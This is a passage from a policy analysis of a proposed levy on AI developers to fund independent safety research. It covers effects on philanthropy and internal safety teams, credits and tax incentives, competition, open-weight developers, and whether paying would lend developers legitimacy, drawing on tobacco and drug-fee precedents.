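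Other philanthropists, who provide most of the money for outside safety research, could also cut back, so the possible loss is much larger than the developers' own gifts. If Coefficient Giving moved $100 million of its 2026 budget to other causes because a levy had raised that amount, safety research would gain nothing overall, though the other causes would gain and researchers would depend less on one funder. Coefficient Giving seems unlikely to withdraw completely while it is trying to expand its AI work quickly.

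Philanthropy may grow without a levy. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Most of that would go to other causes, but less than 1% of it would be far more than developers now give to safety researchers.

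### Would developers cut their own safety teams?

Developers give outsiders only a small part of what they spend on safety. They also employ their own safety researchers and give them computing power, though OpenAI has seldom provided as much as it promised. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on internal safety work, gives $10 million to outsiders and owes a levy of $50 million. Ending its gifts would cover only a fifth of the levy, but it could cover the rest by cutting internal safety work by 8%.

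Outside researchers might not be able to replace some of the lost work, because a company's staff can study a model throughout its training, while an outside team might wait months for permission to see it. The cut would also be easy to hide. A developer could leave 20 safety jobs unfilled, or move staff to product work without changing their titles, and people outside the company might not find out. Cancelling a grant is harder to hide because the recipient knows and can complain.

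Most developers probably would not cut their voluntary safety research in response to a levy. The levy would be the same whether a company employed 100 safety researchers or 200, so hiring another would be just as worthwhile as before. A lot of internal work also helps sell products or avoid expensive accidents, so the company would want it with or without a levy. The risk of cuts is greatest for work that managers see as a public service. If they charge the levy to a fixed "safety" budget, they will have to cut something else from that budget.

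Outside research might also replace some internal work harmlessly. If the fund pays for a good public tool for detecting deception, five developers don't each need to build one. They might even hire more people to use it.

Lawmakers could make cuts easier to notice by requiring developers to report how many people and how much computing power they devote to safety, starting at least a year before the levy begins. The numbers would not be fully reliable, but a drop from 200 safety staff to 120 would at least require an explanation.

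### Credits, matching and a duty to keep giving

Lawmakers could also try to protect voluntary spending directly. The table's example is a developer that gives $20 million voluntarily and then owes a $50 million levy. The assumption is that the developer would keep giving $20 million if there were a remedy and stop giving if there were none.

| Remedy | Developer pays in total | Fund chooses how to spend | Developer chooses how to spend |
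|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| Full credit for gifts | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Half credit for gifts | $60 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Duty to keep giving | $70 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| Levy money matches gifts | $70 million | $30 million | $40 million |

A full credit is the worst of these options. It adds nothing to the total, and giving costs the developer nothing because it would otherwise owe the same money to the fund. The developer might as well give the whole $50 million to projects it likes and leave the fund with nothing. With a half credit, each dollar given costs the developer 50 cents, so it has some reason to care what it is paying for.

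Any credit would also encourage companies to relabel other spending as safety research. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in AI tools, training and technical support to help protect essential services from cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This may be valuable, but it is not independent research, and some of it may introduce future customers to OpenAI's products. If 5% of it counted towards a full credit, the credit would cancel a $50 million levy.

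*A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) describes the $200 million Anthropic has promised for outside research on AI's economic effects. That is 40 times the size of the company's wellbeing programme, but the research is about jobs and incomes, not catastrophic accidents. If safety were defined loosely enough to include it, the money could cover a 0.1% levy on Anthropic's present revenue for about two and a half years.

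A duty to keep giving protects the most money if companies obey it. But it would bind a developer that had given $20 million and require nothing extra from a rival that had given nothing. Developers that expected the law would also have a reason to cut their gifts beforehand. Lawmakers could prevent that by basing the duty on gifts from the years before the bill appeared, but a fixed sum would soon become trivial for a company whose revenue was tripling.

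If the duty also covered internal work, a company could define safety work narrowly in the base year and broadly afterwards. Suppose it spends $100 million a year on safety. It could leave out borderline projects and report $80 million for the base year, then include them and report $100 million for the same work the next year. It could then cut $20 million of real safety work and still meet its target.

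In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Dean Karlan and John List tested matching with letters to more than 50,000 past donors to an American non-profit. Letters offering to match donations raised 19% more on average than letters that didn't, and a match of $3 for each dollar worked no better than $1. Companies may respond differently. Matching with money from an AI levy would also let developers direct funds that the law meant to keep out of their control. A company could pay fellows it hoped to recruit, call the stipends a research grant and have the fund double them.

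The fund could match only gifts to programmes that choose their own projects, as the Alignment Project does. That would solve much of the problem, but the fund would still spend levy money matching some gifts that developers would have made anyway. Because current gifts are so small, the simplest choice is to set the levy well above them, offer no credits and accept that some gifts will stop.

### A tax credit for safety research

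Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, has proposed rewarding developers for safety research instead of charging them. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* explains that a developer could claim a 25% tax credit on qualifying research if it spent more than in the previous year, published its findings and maintained a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The credit would mainly support developers' own teams, where a levy might do the most unseen damage.

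In the group's example, a company with $1 billion in pre-tax income spends $40 million on such research, 25% of which is $10 million. The group calls this $10 million a credit but then describes it as income that would be exempt from tax. A credit would save the company the full $10 million, while an exemption would save it only $2.1 million at the standard 21% rate, or about 5% of what it spent on the research.

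Some of the main frontier developers pay no federal income tax, so an ordinary tax credit would give them nothing for now. Haykel suggests loss-making companies could receive the credit as a payment or sell it to another company. Taxpayers would then pay developers to do research, which is the reverse of a levy.

The requirement to spend more each year is meant to reward new research, but the credit could be expensive. Suppose the company spent $39 million last year and $40 million this year. If the credit covers all $40 million, as the example implies, the government pays $10 million for $1 million of extra research. Limiting the credit to the $1 million increase would cost $250,000, but the company would have much less reason to apply.

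The eight qualifying areas are broad enough to make it easy to relabel existing work. They include alignment and security, but also data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration". The same company could do no new research, move $5 million of existing work on its chatbot's interface into the last category and report $44 million, which would earn it a credit of $11 million. The duty to publish would discourage this if the work contained commercial secrets, but a company might be happy to publish a study of its users' interface preferences.

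## Would a levy protect the largest developers from competition?

A levy on revenue is unlikely to protect the largest developers from competition, because the same small percentage costs a large company far more than a small one. The risk comes from four features that lawmakers might add to it: paperwork that costs every company about the same, a charge that jumps when a company reaches the threshold, seats for large payers on the body that spends the money, and early access to the research results for payers. Better design can remove most of this risk.

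### Costs that are the same for every company

If each payer spends $1 million a year on lawyers, audits and separate accounts for AI, that is 0.002% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion and 0.2% for one earning $500 million. Giving researchers access to models could cost more. Three engineers paid $500,000 each to spend the year helping outside teams would cost $1.5 million, whatever the company's size.

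Levies based on token counts or estimates of training compute worsen this problem, while a levy on reported revenue removes most of it. Faivre and Cen argue that taxes are easier on small companies than other AI rules, because every company already files tax returns but a new safety regime may require a compliance team. The fund could also pay for the engineers' time at smaller developers.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, suggests that fixed costs can reduce competition. It took effect in May 2018 and made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) gave two reasons why it might favour large companies: they have more resources for compliance, and customers may prefer them because their products are better. The published study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies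 that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17% relative to its previous level.

AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* named Google and Facebook as the winners but described the damage as short-term. Under the GDPR, a website took on legal risk with each supplier that handled its visitors' data, so it had a reason to drop the small ones. A company that buys AI services would take on no such risk under a levy, whether or not its supplier paid it. The study is therefore better evidence about reporting and access duties than about a 0.5% charge.

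### The jump at the threshold

Exempting small developers spares them the fixed costs, but it creates a new obstacle to growth if a company owes the levy on all its revenue once that revenue passes $500 million. At 0.5%, a higher rate than in the earlier examples, a company crossing the threshold would suddenly owe $2.5 million. The table compares this with a levy on only the revenue above $500 million, which would start at zero and rise gradually.

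| Revenue | Bill if 0.5% applies to all revenue | Bill if 0.5% applies above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $0 | $0 |
| $501 million | $2.505 million | $5,000 |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $47.5 million |
| $50 billion | $250 million | $247.5 million |

With a profit margin of 10%, a developer facing the jump would need about $526 million of revenue to make as much profit as it did at $500 million. A developer growing by 10% a year would take more than six months to get there. One tripling its revenue each year would take about two and a half weeks, so it would be barely affected. The jump therefore harms smaller, slow-growing competitors most, while the largest developers are far above the threshold.

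Charging the levy only on revenue above $500 million would cost the fund very little. At their November run rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would owe $650 million between them instead of $655 million. The exemption would also give smaller companies a slight reason to stay independent. A developer with $500 million in revenue would owe nothing on its own, but if a much larger rival bought it, the same sales would add $2.5 million to the rival's bill.

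A fixed model threshold also catches more small companies over time, and Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that some may be unable to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest basing the threshold on the company instead, for example by covering those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that a high spending threshold would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards concentration. They think it would be obvious if a developer divided its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold, because the industry has so few members.

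If the charge depended on revenue above $500 million, a newcomer with very low sales that passed the spending threshold would have to file a return but would owe nothing, unless the law also set a minimum charge.

### What happens when small companies pay flat fees?

American drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly flat fees to cover the cost of reviewing their products. According to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, an application that includes clinical data costs $4,600,753 in the year to September 2027. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for most approved products. This annual fee is more than 8% of revenue for a drug with sales of $5 million, and less than 0.01% for one with sales of $5 billion.

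The FDA gives small companies some relief by waiving the application fee for the first drug submitted by a business with fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates. The business pays the normal fee for later applications. FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* lists 24 small-business waivers in 2023 and 10 in 2025, when companies paid fees for 68 applications. These figures count an application charged half the fee as half an application. Over the seven years from 2019, small-business waivers covered about 14% of the total.

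The FDA sets the total it wants to collect before it sets the fee, as under a budget-first levy, so the waivers raise the fee for everyone else. In 2025 it aimed to collect about $296 million from applications. The fee was $4.3 million, but it could have been roughly $3.8 million if the FDA had also charged for the 10 waived applications. An exemption from a levy on AI revenue would shift much less onto the other companies, because the exempt ones would have owed little.

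Even with the waivers, the fees remain a concern. As FDA commissioner, Marty Makary said he would like lower fees to reduce the barrier for small companies and individual inventors, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in drug regulation.

The fees for generic drugs, which began in October 2012, were harder on small companies. They had no exemption for small businesses or first applications, and included a yearly charge for each factory. *Economic Impacts of the Generic Drug User Fee Act Fee Structure* (2017) found that the ten largest companies held nearly 50% of approvals but paid about 14% of the factory fees, so the other companies paid about six times as much per approval. It concluded that the system penalised small, new and foreign companies.

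*The Generic Drug User Fee Amendments* (Berndt, Conti and Murphy, 2018) found that the number of generic drug factories fell by about 10–11% between 2013 and 2017. The fees may have contributed, but production was also moving abroad, so the drop does not show how many factories closed because of the fees.

The FDA has since proposed a draft plan for 2028 to 2032 that would lower application fees for generic drugs and raise yearly programme fees to compensate, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That should help newcomers, which have to pay for an application before they have anything to sell.

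Drug fees closely resemble a flat charge on each AI developer and are much less like a percentage of revenue, which takes little from a company with few sales. The generic drug fees show that even a charge for a useful public service can be a heavy burden on small companies if it isn't adjusted for their size.

### Who would finally bear the cost?

A developer could cover the levy by raising its prices, getting discounts from its suppliers or leaving less profit for its investors. Customers and investors would probably bear nearly all of it, since the companies that make advanced chips have no reason to cut prices while demand exceeds supply.

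Suppose five developers sell similar models. Each charges $100 for a certain amount of work and spends $60 running the model to do it. The levy takes 0.5% of the $100, or 50 cents. Of this, 20 cents is 0.5% of the $40 margin, which doesn't change the most profitable price, because a company that keeps 99.5% of its margin still wants that margin to be as large as possible. The other 30 cents is 0.5% of the running cost, and it affects the price the same way a rise in electricity costs would.

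Economists often use a model by Antoine Augustin Cournot, a 19th-century French mathematician, to study markets with a few sellers. In its simplest version, the companies sell identical products and demand falls steadily as the price rises. The effect of the levy is then:

price rise = extra cost × k / (n + 1)

In a market of five developers, if all five pay a levy of 50 cents per sale, the price rises by 25 cents, so customers and developers each bear half. If one developer is exempt, the price rises by 20 cents. The four that pay each lose 30 cents per sale, and the exempt developer gains 20 cents because it charges the higher price without paying the levy.

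An exemption would be worth about $800,000 a year to a developer with sales of $400 million. The developer could keep the money or charge slightly less than its larger rivals to win customers. The more similar its products were to theirs, the more customers it would win. Foreign developers outside the levy's reach would have the same advantage.

Real prices may not follow the model. Developers competing for market share may already charge less than the most profitable price and be unwilling to raise it. Their investors would then bear the whole levy. An exempt rival would gain nothing on each sale, although its competitors would have slightly less money to spend. There is no direct evidence yet on how AI companies would pass on a levy.

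Small companies that build products on other developers' models could lose a little. Faivre and Cen warn that a badly designed tax could shift costs onto these companies and onto poorer users. If prices rose by 0.25%, a start-up that spent $50 million a year on models would pay an extra $125,000. But a developer that also sold a competing product would owe the levy on that product's full price, while the start-up would pay only the increase in model prices.

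### Seats on the board and early access to results

The largest developers could gain much more from controlling the research than they lost by paying for it. Suppose the fund allocates seats according to contributions, and the two largest developers use theirs to support a safety test that costs $5 million to run on each model. If regulators or customers came to expect the test, testing one model would cost 0.01% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion and 1% for one earning $500 million. The test might still be worthwhile, but the two largest developers would have little reason to look for a cheaper one.

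An arm's-length body with no seats for companies that pay the levy would remove this advantage. It would still need technical advice from developers, but it could take that advice in public and include companies exempt from the levy. It could also require the researchers it funds to report what their methods would cost a small developer.

Large companies could still influence the law that created the body. Faivre and Cen note that AI companies are rich and technically skilled, while the people a tax is meant to help are scattered. They worry that lobbying would produce a weak tax that protected established companies. They cite evidence that firms that lobby more tend to pay lower tax rates.

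Negotiations over a levy can change who is exempt from it. Congress has to renew the FDA's drug fees every five years, and Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* describes more than a year of talks between the agency and the industry over the next version. The FDA proposed limiting the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States, so an exemption meant to help newcomers would also protect domestic companies from foreign ones. The agency has to send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027.

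Early access to results could give a developer an advantage even without a seat on the board. If a new tool saved each developer $10 million a year on safety testing, a six-month head start would be worth $5 million to each company that had it. A levy would create this advantage if it rewarded payers with confidential briefings or exclusive licences. It might also do so by accident, because a developer that hosts an experiment on its own servers can often see the results first.

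The fund should therefore publish its results to everyone at the same time and license its tools for any company to use. If researchers find a dangerous flaw, they should privately warn every developer whose models may have it, not just those that pay the levy. Warnings from the fund would also avoid the competition-law risk that Ball sees in developers sharing such information directly.

Published research would still benefit large developers somewhat more, because a company with 200 safety researchers can put a new method to use faster than one with five. The fund could narrow the gap by paying for clear instructions and for versions of the method that work on smaller models.

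### Could a levy help smaller rivals?

A levy with a high exemption and open results would tend to favour smaller developers. Suppose a set of tests for dangerous biological knowledge costs $5 million to develop. A company earning $100 million a year would have to spend 5% of its revenue to develop them itself. If the fund develops and publishes the tests, the company gets them for free, while a rival earning $50 billion has contributed nearly $250 million to the fund.

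Large and small developers could both use safety tests published by levy-funded research. A large developer could easily have afforded its own, but a small one might have gone without and then struggled to persuade a bank or hospital that its model was safe to buy. Published research could therefore help small developers compete for customers who care about safety, as well as protecting the public.

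The levy would still have little effect on competition, either by entrenching the largest developers or by weakening them. A single training run at frontier scale costs about $144 million on the earlier estimate, so free tests worth $5 million would not turn many start-ups into frontier developers. Faivre and Cen list compute, energy, data and skilled staff among the scarce resources that smaller rivals cannot easily match. OpenAI would pay nearly $250 million, about 0.13% of its planned yearly spending on compute.

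### Developers that give their models away

Developers of open-weight models need separate treatment because they can train very large models while earning little revenue. Suppose one spends $1 billion a year on development and earns $20 million from technical support. A levy on revenue above $500 million would cost it nothing. A flat charge of $33.3 million, as in the earlier example with three developers, would exceed its revenue. If it used 5% of the group's compute, its share of a $100 million levy on compute would be $5 million, a quarter of its revenue.

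Either of the last two charges could push the developer to stop releasing its models or to sell access to them instead. That would hurt competition more widely, because start-ups can build on open-weight models without paying a large developer, and free models limit how much other developers can charge. Ball lists competitiveness, open science and the spread of technology among the benefits of open-weight models.

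An open model that earns little can still be risky, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer usually can't monitor what they do with it. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but warned that this could change. There is a reasonable case for asking developers of open models to contribute something, even if their models earn almost nothing.

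The minimum charge of 0.02% of development spending would come to $200,000 for this developer, or 1% of its revenue. The developer could afford this and would have little reason to change how it releases models.

Faivre and Cen mention exempting open-weight models as an option for taxes aimed at harms caused by the pursuit of profit. Such an exemption would be risky for a research levy, because a company with $200 billion of advertising revenue could give away a powerful model to weaken rivals that depend on selling theirs, and owe nothing. Without the exemption, the minimum charge would still collect $10 million from that company if it spent $50 billion a year on AI development.

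Cloud companies can also earn money from models that others give away. A levy on frontier developers would not cover a cloud company's sales of access to an open-weight model it had not developed. If those sales came to $1 billion, extending the levy to them at a rate of 0.5% would raise up to $5 million, but the small businesses that chose the open model because it was cheap would bear part of the cost.

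## Would paying a levy confer legitimacy on developers?

Even if a levy left competition unchanged, it could help developers by making their work look more acceptable than it is. Critics may mean that companies would treat payment as permission to keep taking risks, that paying would improve their reputation with customers, investors and lawmakers, or that the money would influence the researchers who receive it. An independent fund would prevent most of the influence on researchers and some of the gain in reputation. It is harder to stop companies from treating payment as permission, because that depends on what else lawmakers do about AI.

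### Does payment feel like permission?

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind if parents collected their children late. Gneezy and Rustichini counted the late arrivals over 20 weeks in 1998. In week 5, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The other four centres had no fine. In week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

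| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the six centres and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations but could not tell which was right. Parents may have worried at first that a centre would exclude a child whose parents were late too often, then learned from the fine that nothing worse than a small charge would happen. Or they may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour that they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy for ten shekels, less than the price of an hour's babysitting.

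Later results are mixed. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres and again found more lateness, especially among families who had often been late before. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues) described a similar situation in an online survey, and respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine. People may not behave as they predict, but lateness also fell after Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, introduced a real fine. *La construction d’une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups at the town's 32 centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town had also consulted parents, explained the trouble that lateness caused staff, and kept the power to exclude children in extreme cases.

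A levy on revenue differs from all these fines because a developer owes the same amount whether it is careful or reckless, so paying it doesn't buy the right to release a dangerous model. A closer comparison would be a day-care centre that added 10 shekels to every family's monthly bill to pay for staff to stay late. It is plausible that some parents would then feel they had already paid and might as well come late, but none of these studies tested this.

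Developers also have reasons for restraint that parents lack, including lawsuits, regulators and their own staff. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns. Managers could tell worried employees that the company already pays for independent research, but someone prepared to resign seems unlikely to accept that answer.

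The idea that a small fine shows how lenient the authorities are applies better to AI. If lawmakers respond to the risk of catastrophe with a 0.1% levy and nothing else, developers learn to expect nothing worse, even though the levy could be far less than the damage they risk causing. The law should therefore state that paying the levy is not a defence in court and does not excuse developers from safety rules. It should also leave regulators with stronger penalties, as the French town did.

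A charge that varied with conduct, such as a tax on risky training runs, would be more likely to look like a price. Economists who favour such taxes want companies to treat them as prices, but this protects the public only if the tax is set at roughly the right level.

### What tobacco companies gained by funding research

In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer grew, the heads of the largest US tobacco companies set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers, the companies promised to cooperate with public health experts.

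*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes what followed. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose which projects to fund. They rejected proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous, and looked for projects that might attribute lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. The grants were also useful in court, where jurors at a 1990 trial in Mississippi saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

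Another industry body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, funded studies of asthma and allergies that played down the harm from second-hand smoke, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*. A 1998 legal settlement required both bodies to close (*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*).

The companies didn't need to falsify anything to benefit from this arrangement. Respectable scientists took the money, which helped the companies' reputation, and the lawyers chose topics that were unlikely to damage sales.

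### Does sponsorship change the results?

Researchers have measured the link between sponsorship and results most thoroughly in medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 studies in 2012 and found that industry-funded trials were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. Its 2017 update used 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials and reached similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

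The 2012 review found no difference between the two groups on standard checks for bias. One possible explanation was that some reports of industry-funded trials contained conclusions that their data didn't justify. The pattern also varies by field. Of 11 studies of surgical research, five found a link between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results for 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those that also had other funders. Companies may mainly test products that they expect to work, so these percentages don't measure bias. Sponsors were also closely involved in these trials, since about 80% had at least one author with ties to the industry.

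Technology companies fund many of the academics who study AI. Abdalla and Abdalla examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They found funding information for 33 who had published on AI ethics, and 19 (58%) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. When support for their studies and past jobs are also counted, 32 of the 33 had some financial connection to these companies.

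These figures show that industry money is common, but not what effect it has. The share with direct funding was also 58% among AI professors as a whole, and the study did not compare the findings of funded and unfunded researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need grants will drift towards questions that companies like, even if nobody means to influence them. Leaked documents show that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone", which is some evidence that companies care about tone, although employees are easier to direct than professors.

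The table separates the effects that require the payer to choose who gets the money from those that don't.

| Effect | How it happens | Must the payer choose the recipients? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers avoid awkward questions | They hope for another grant from the same company | Yes |
| Money goes to harmless topics | The company's staff or lawyers select the projects | Yes |
| Results favour the sponsor | The sponsor helps to design, run or write up the study | No, control over the study is enough |
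| The company gains a good name | People see the spending as generous | No, but the spending must look voluntary |
| The company feels entitled to carry on | Payment seems to settle the matter | No |

### What changes when payment is compulsory

Supporters of a levy can reply that most of this evidence is about gifts and sponsorship. A company earns little gratitude for a payment that the law requires. Every developer would also pay at the same rate, so customers could not tell from the payments which developer cared most about safety.

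A levy distributed by an arm's-length body also prevents developers from deciding which researchers get funded. If a university team depends on one developer for $800,000 a year and publishes an embarrassing result, the developer can decline to renew the grant. Under a levy, the developer owes the same amount whatever the team publishes, and the team applies to the arm's-length body for its next grant. That body can also fund research on questions a donor would rather avoid, such as whether a company's safety claims are true.

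Abdalla and Abdalla think that disclosing conflicts of interest only reveals that a problem exists. They would rather end or severely restrict financial relationships between companies and academics. A levy does this while still funding research with the companies' money.

That could bring in researchers who refuse gifts from the industry. In 2004 a society of tobacco researchers and campaigners objected after two posters at its annual meeting acknowledged funding from Philip Morris. Its position statement, *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* (Hedley, 2004), expressed regret over even two such cases. Yet public money raised from cigarettes is widely acceptable. California voters approved a cigarette tax in 1988, and the state reserves 5% of the revenue for tobacco research, including research on tobacco-related disease. Scientists who would never take a grant from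 Philip Morris can apply for that money.

Even without a levy, AI safety researchers may soon find industry money hard to avoid. Much of the expected growth in philanthropy comes from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so donors could lose money if research led to strict limits on those companies. A fund that receives cash under a fixed law would have less to lose from such limits.

### Where the reply is weaker

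A developer could still advertise a compulsory payment. If it owed $50 million a year, it could truthfully call itself one of the largest funders of independent safety research. A ban on such claims might conflict with US free-speech law. The fund could instead publish each company's payment as a percentage of its revenue, since 0.1% sounds less generous than $50 million.

A rate-first levy gives the fund a financial interest in the industry's growth. Suppose the levy rate is 0.1% and the industry's revenue is about to triple from $100 billion. Research that persuades the government to halt growth for a year would then cost the fund $200 million. Individual researchers might hardly think about this, but the fund's managers would have a reason to prefer research on making growth safer over research on whether to slow it. A budget-first levy mostly removes this conflict, because the fund receives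 the same amount whether or not the industry grows. It would still raise nothing if the research led to a ban on frontier development, so people who want such a ban may never fully trust the fund.

Developers can also recreate the link between payer and researcher by controlling access to their models. A team with a secure grant may soften its criticism if it needs the company's permission for its next study. Abdalla and Abdalla say critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, and think legislation could force companies to provide that access. Giving large payers seats on the fund's board would cause similar problems. British researchers protested when the research funder for the country's gambling levy listed the gambling industry among possible partners.

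Researchers may have personal interests too. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who assess AI companies may own shares in them, often because they used to work there, or may later take jobs with them. A levy would not change either incentive. The fund could bar people from studying companies whose shares they hold. It could also forbid them to join a developer afterwards, but that could discourage some of the best applicants.

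### The dispute over Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that can improve itself. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

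More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories include both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The organisers complain, among other things, that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development.

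An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to create "a race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful and show that care can be profitable. Its claim to be safer than its rivals has some support. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose chair signed the statement, ranked Anthropic first of nine developers in its 2026 safety index, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. But its grade was only a C+. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that a company can be the best option and still not be good enough.

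The statement does not discuss a research levy, but it helps explain why voluntary research grants can be a bargain for developers. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares. If its reputation for safety increased that amount by 0.1%, it gained $81 million, about 16 times what it has pledged for research on users' wellbeing. A levy would not set Anthropic apart, because its rivals would pay it too. People who object to safety branding therefore have some reason to prefer a levy to voluntary grants.

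### Would a levy replace binding safety standards?

The signatories' complaint about lobbying suggests a more serious danger, that developers might support a levy to avoid stricter rules. At Anthropic's November revenue run rate, a 0.1% levy would cost it $81 million a year. A safety standard that delayed a new model and cost the company 1% of a year's revenue would be ten times as expensive. A developer in that position would benefit financially from offering to pay the levy if lawmakers dropped the standard.

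Tobacco companies made a similar calculation when they promoted voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels to prevent effective regulation and gain access to governments. A planning document from 1989 shows they knew the agreements didn't work, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. A levy would at least be compulsory, but an industry can also back a mild law to avoid a stricter one.

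Research can also provide an excuse for delay. In 1986 the tobacco council presented the health effects of smoking as unresolved and in need of further study. AI researchers do have many unresolved questions, which would make the same excuse more convincing. Lawmakers who had just created a fund with four-year grants might wait for the results before setting standards.

Others expect funding and standards to strengthen each other. Koivula and Tlaie say that their voluntary assessment fund would not be enough without professional rules, accreditation and clear liability for harm. Their model is TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into a trusted inspector of many other products. The owners had good reason to want honest inspections, since an explosion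 could destroy their own property, whereas tobacco companies had no such reason to want honest research on cancer. AI developers are somewhere in between, since they would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster.

The same reasoning applies to a levy. A rule against releasing models that help beginners make biological weapons needs a reliable test of how much help a model gives. The fund could pay researchers to develop that test, since regulators might otherwise have to rely on a developer's own. The rule would oblige developers to act on the result. Without the rule, a company could read an alarming study and release the model anyway.

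There is no direct evidence on whether a research levy makes lawmakers more or less willing to pass safety standards. A levy is most likely to replace standards if both are part of one political bargain. The FRONTIER Act would already override some state laws, and a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Adding a levy to a bill like that could make it look stronger without making any model safer.

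Lawmakers could reduce the risk by setting deadlines for safety standards that do not depend on the fund's research. They should refuse to weaken existing rules in exchange for the levy. If Congress rejected a small levy, philanthropists could provide the money instead, but they could not replace a law that stops a company from releasing a dangerous model.
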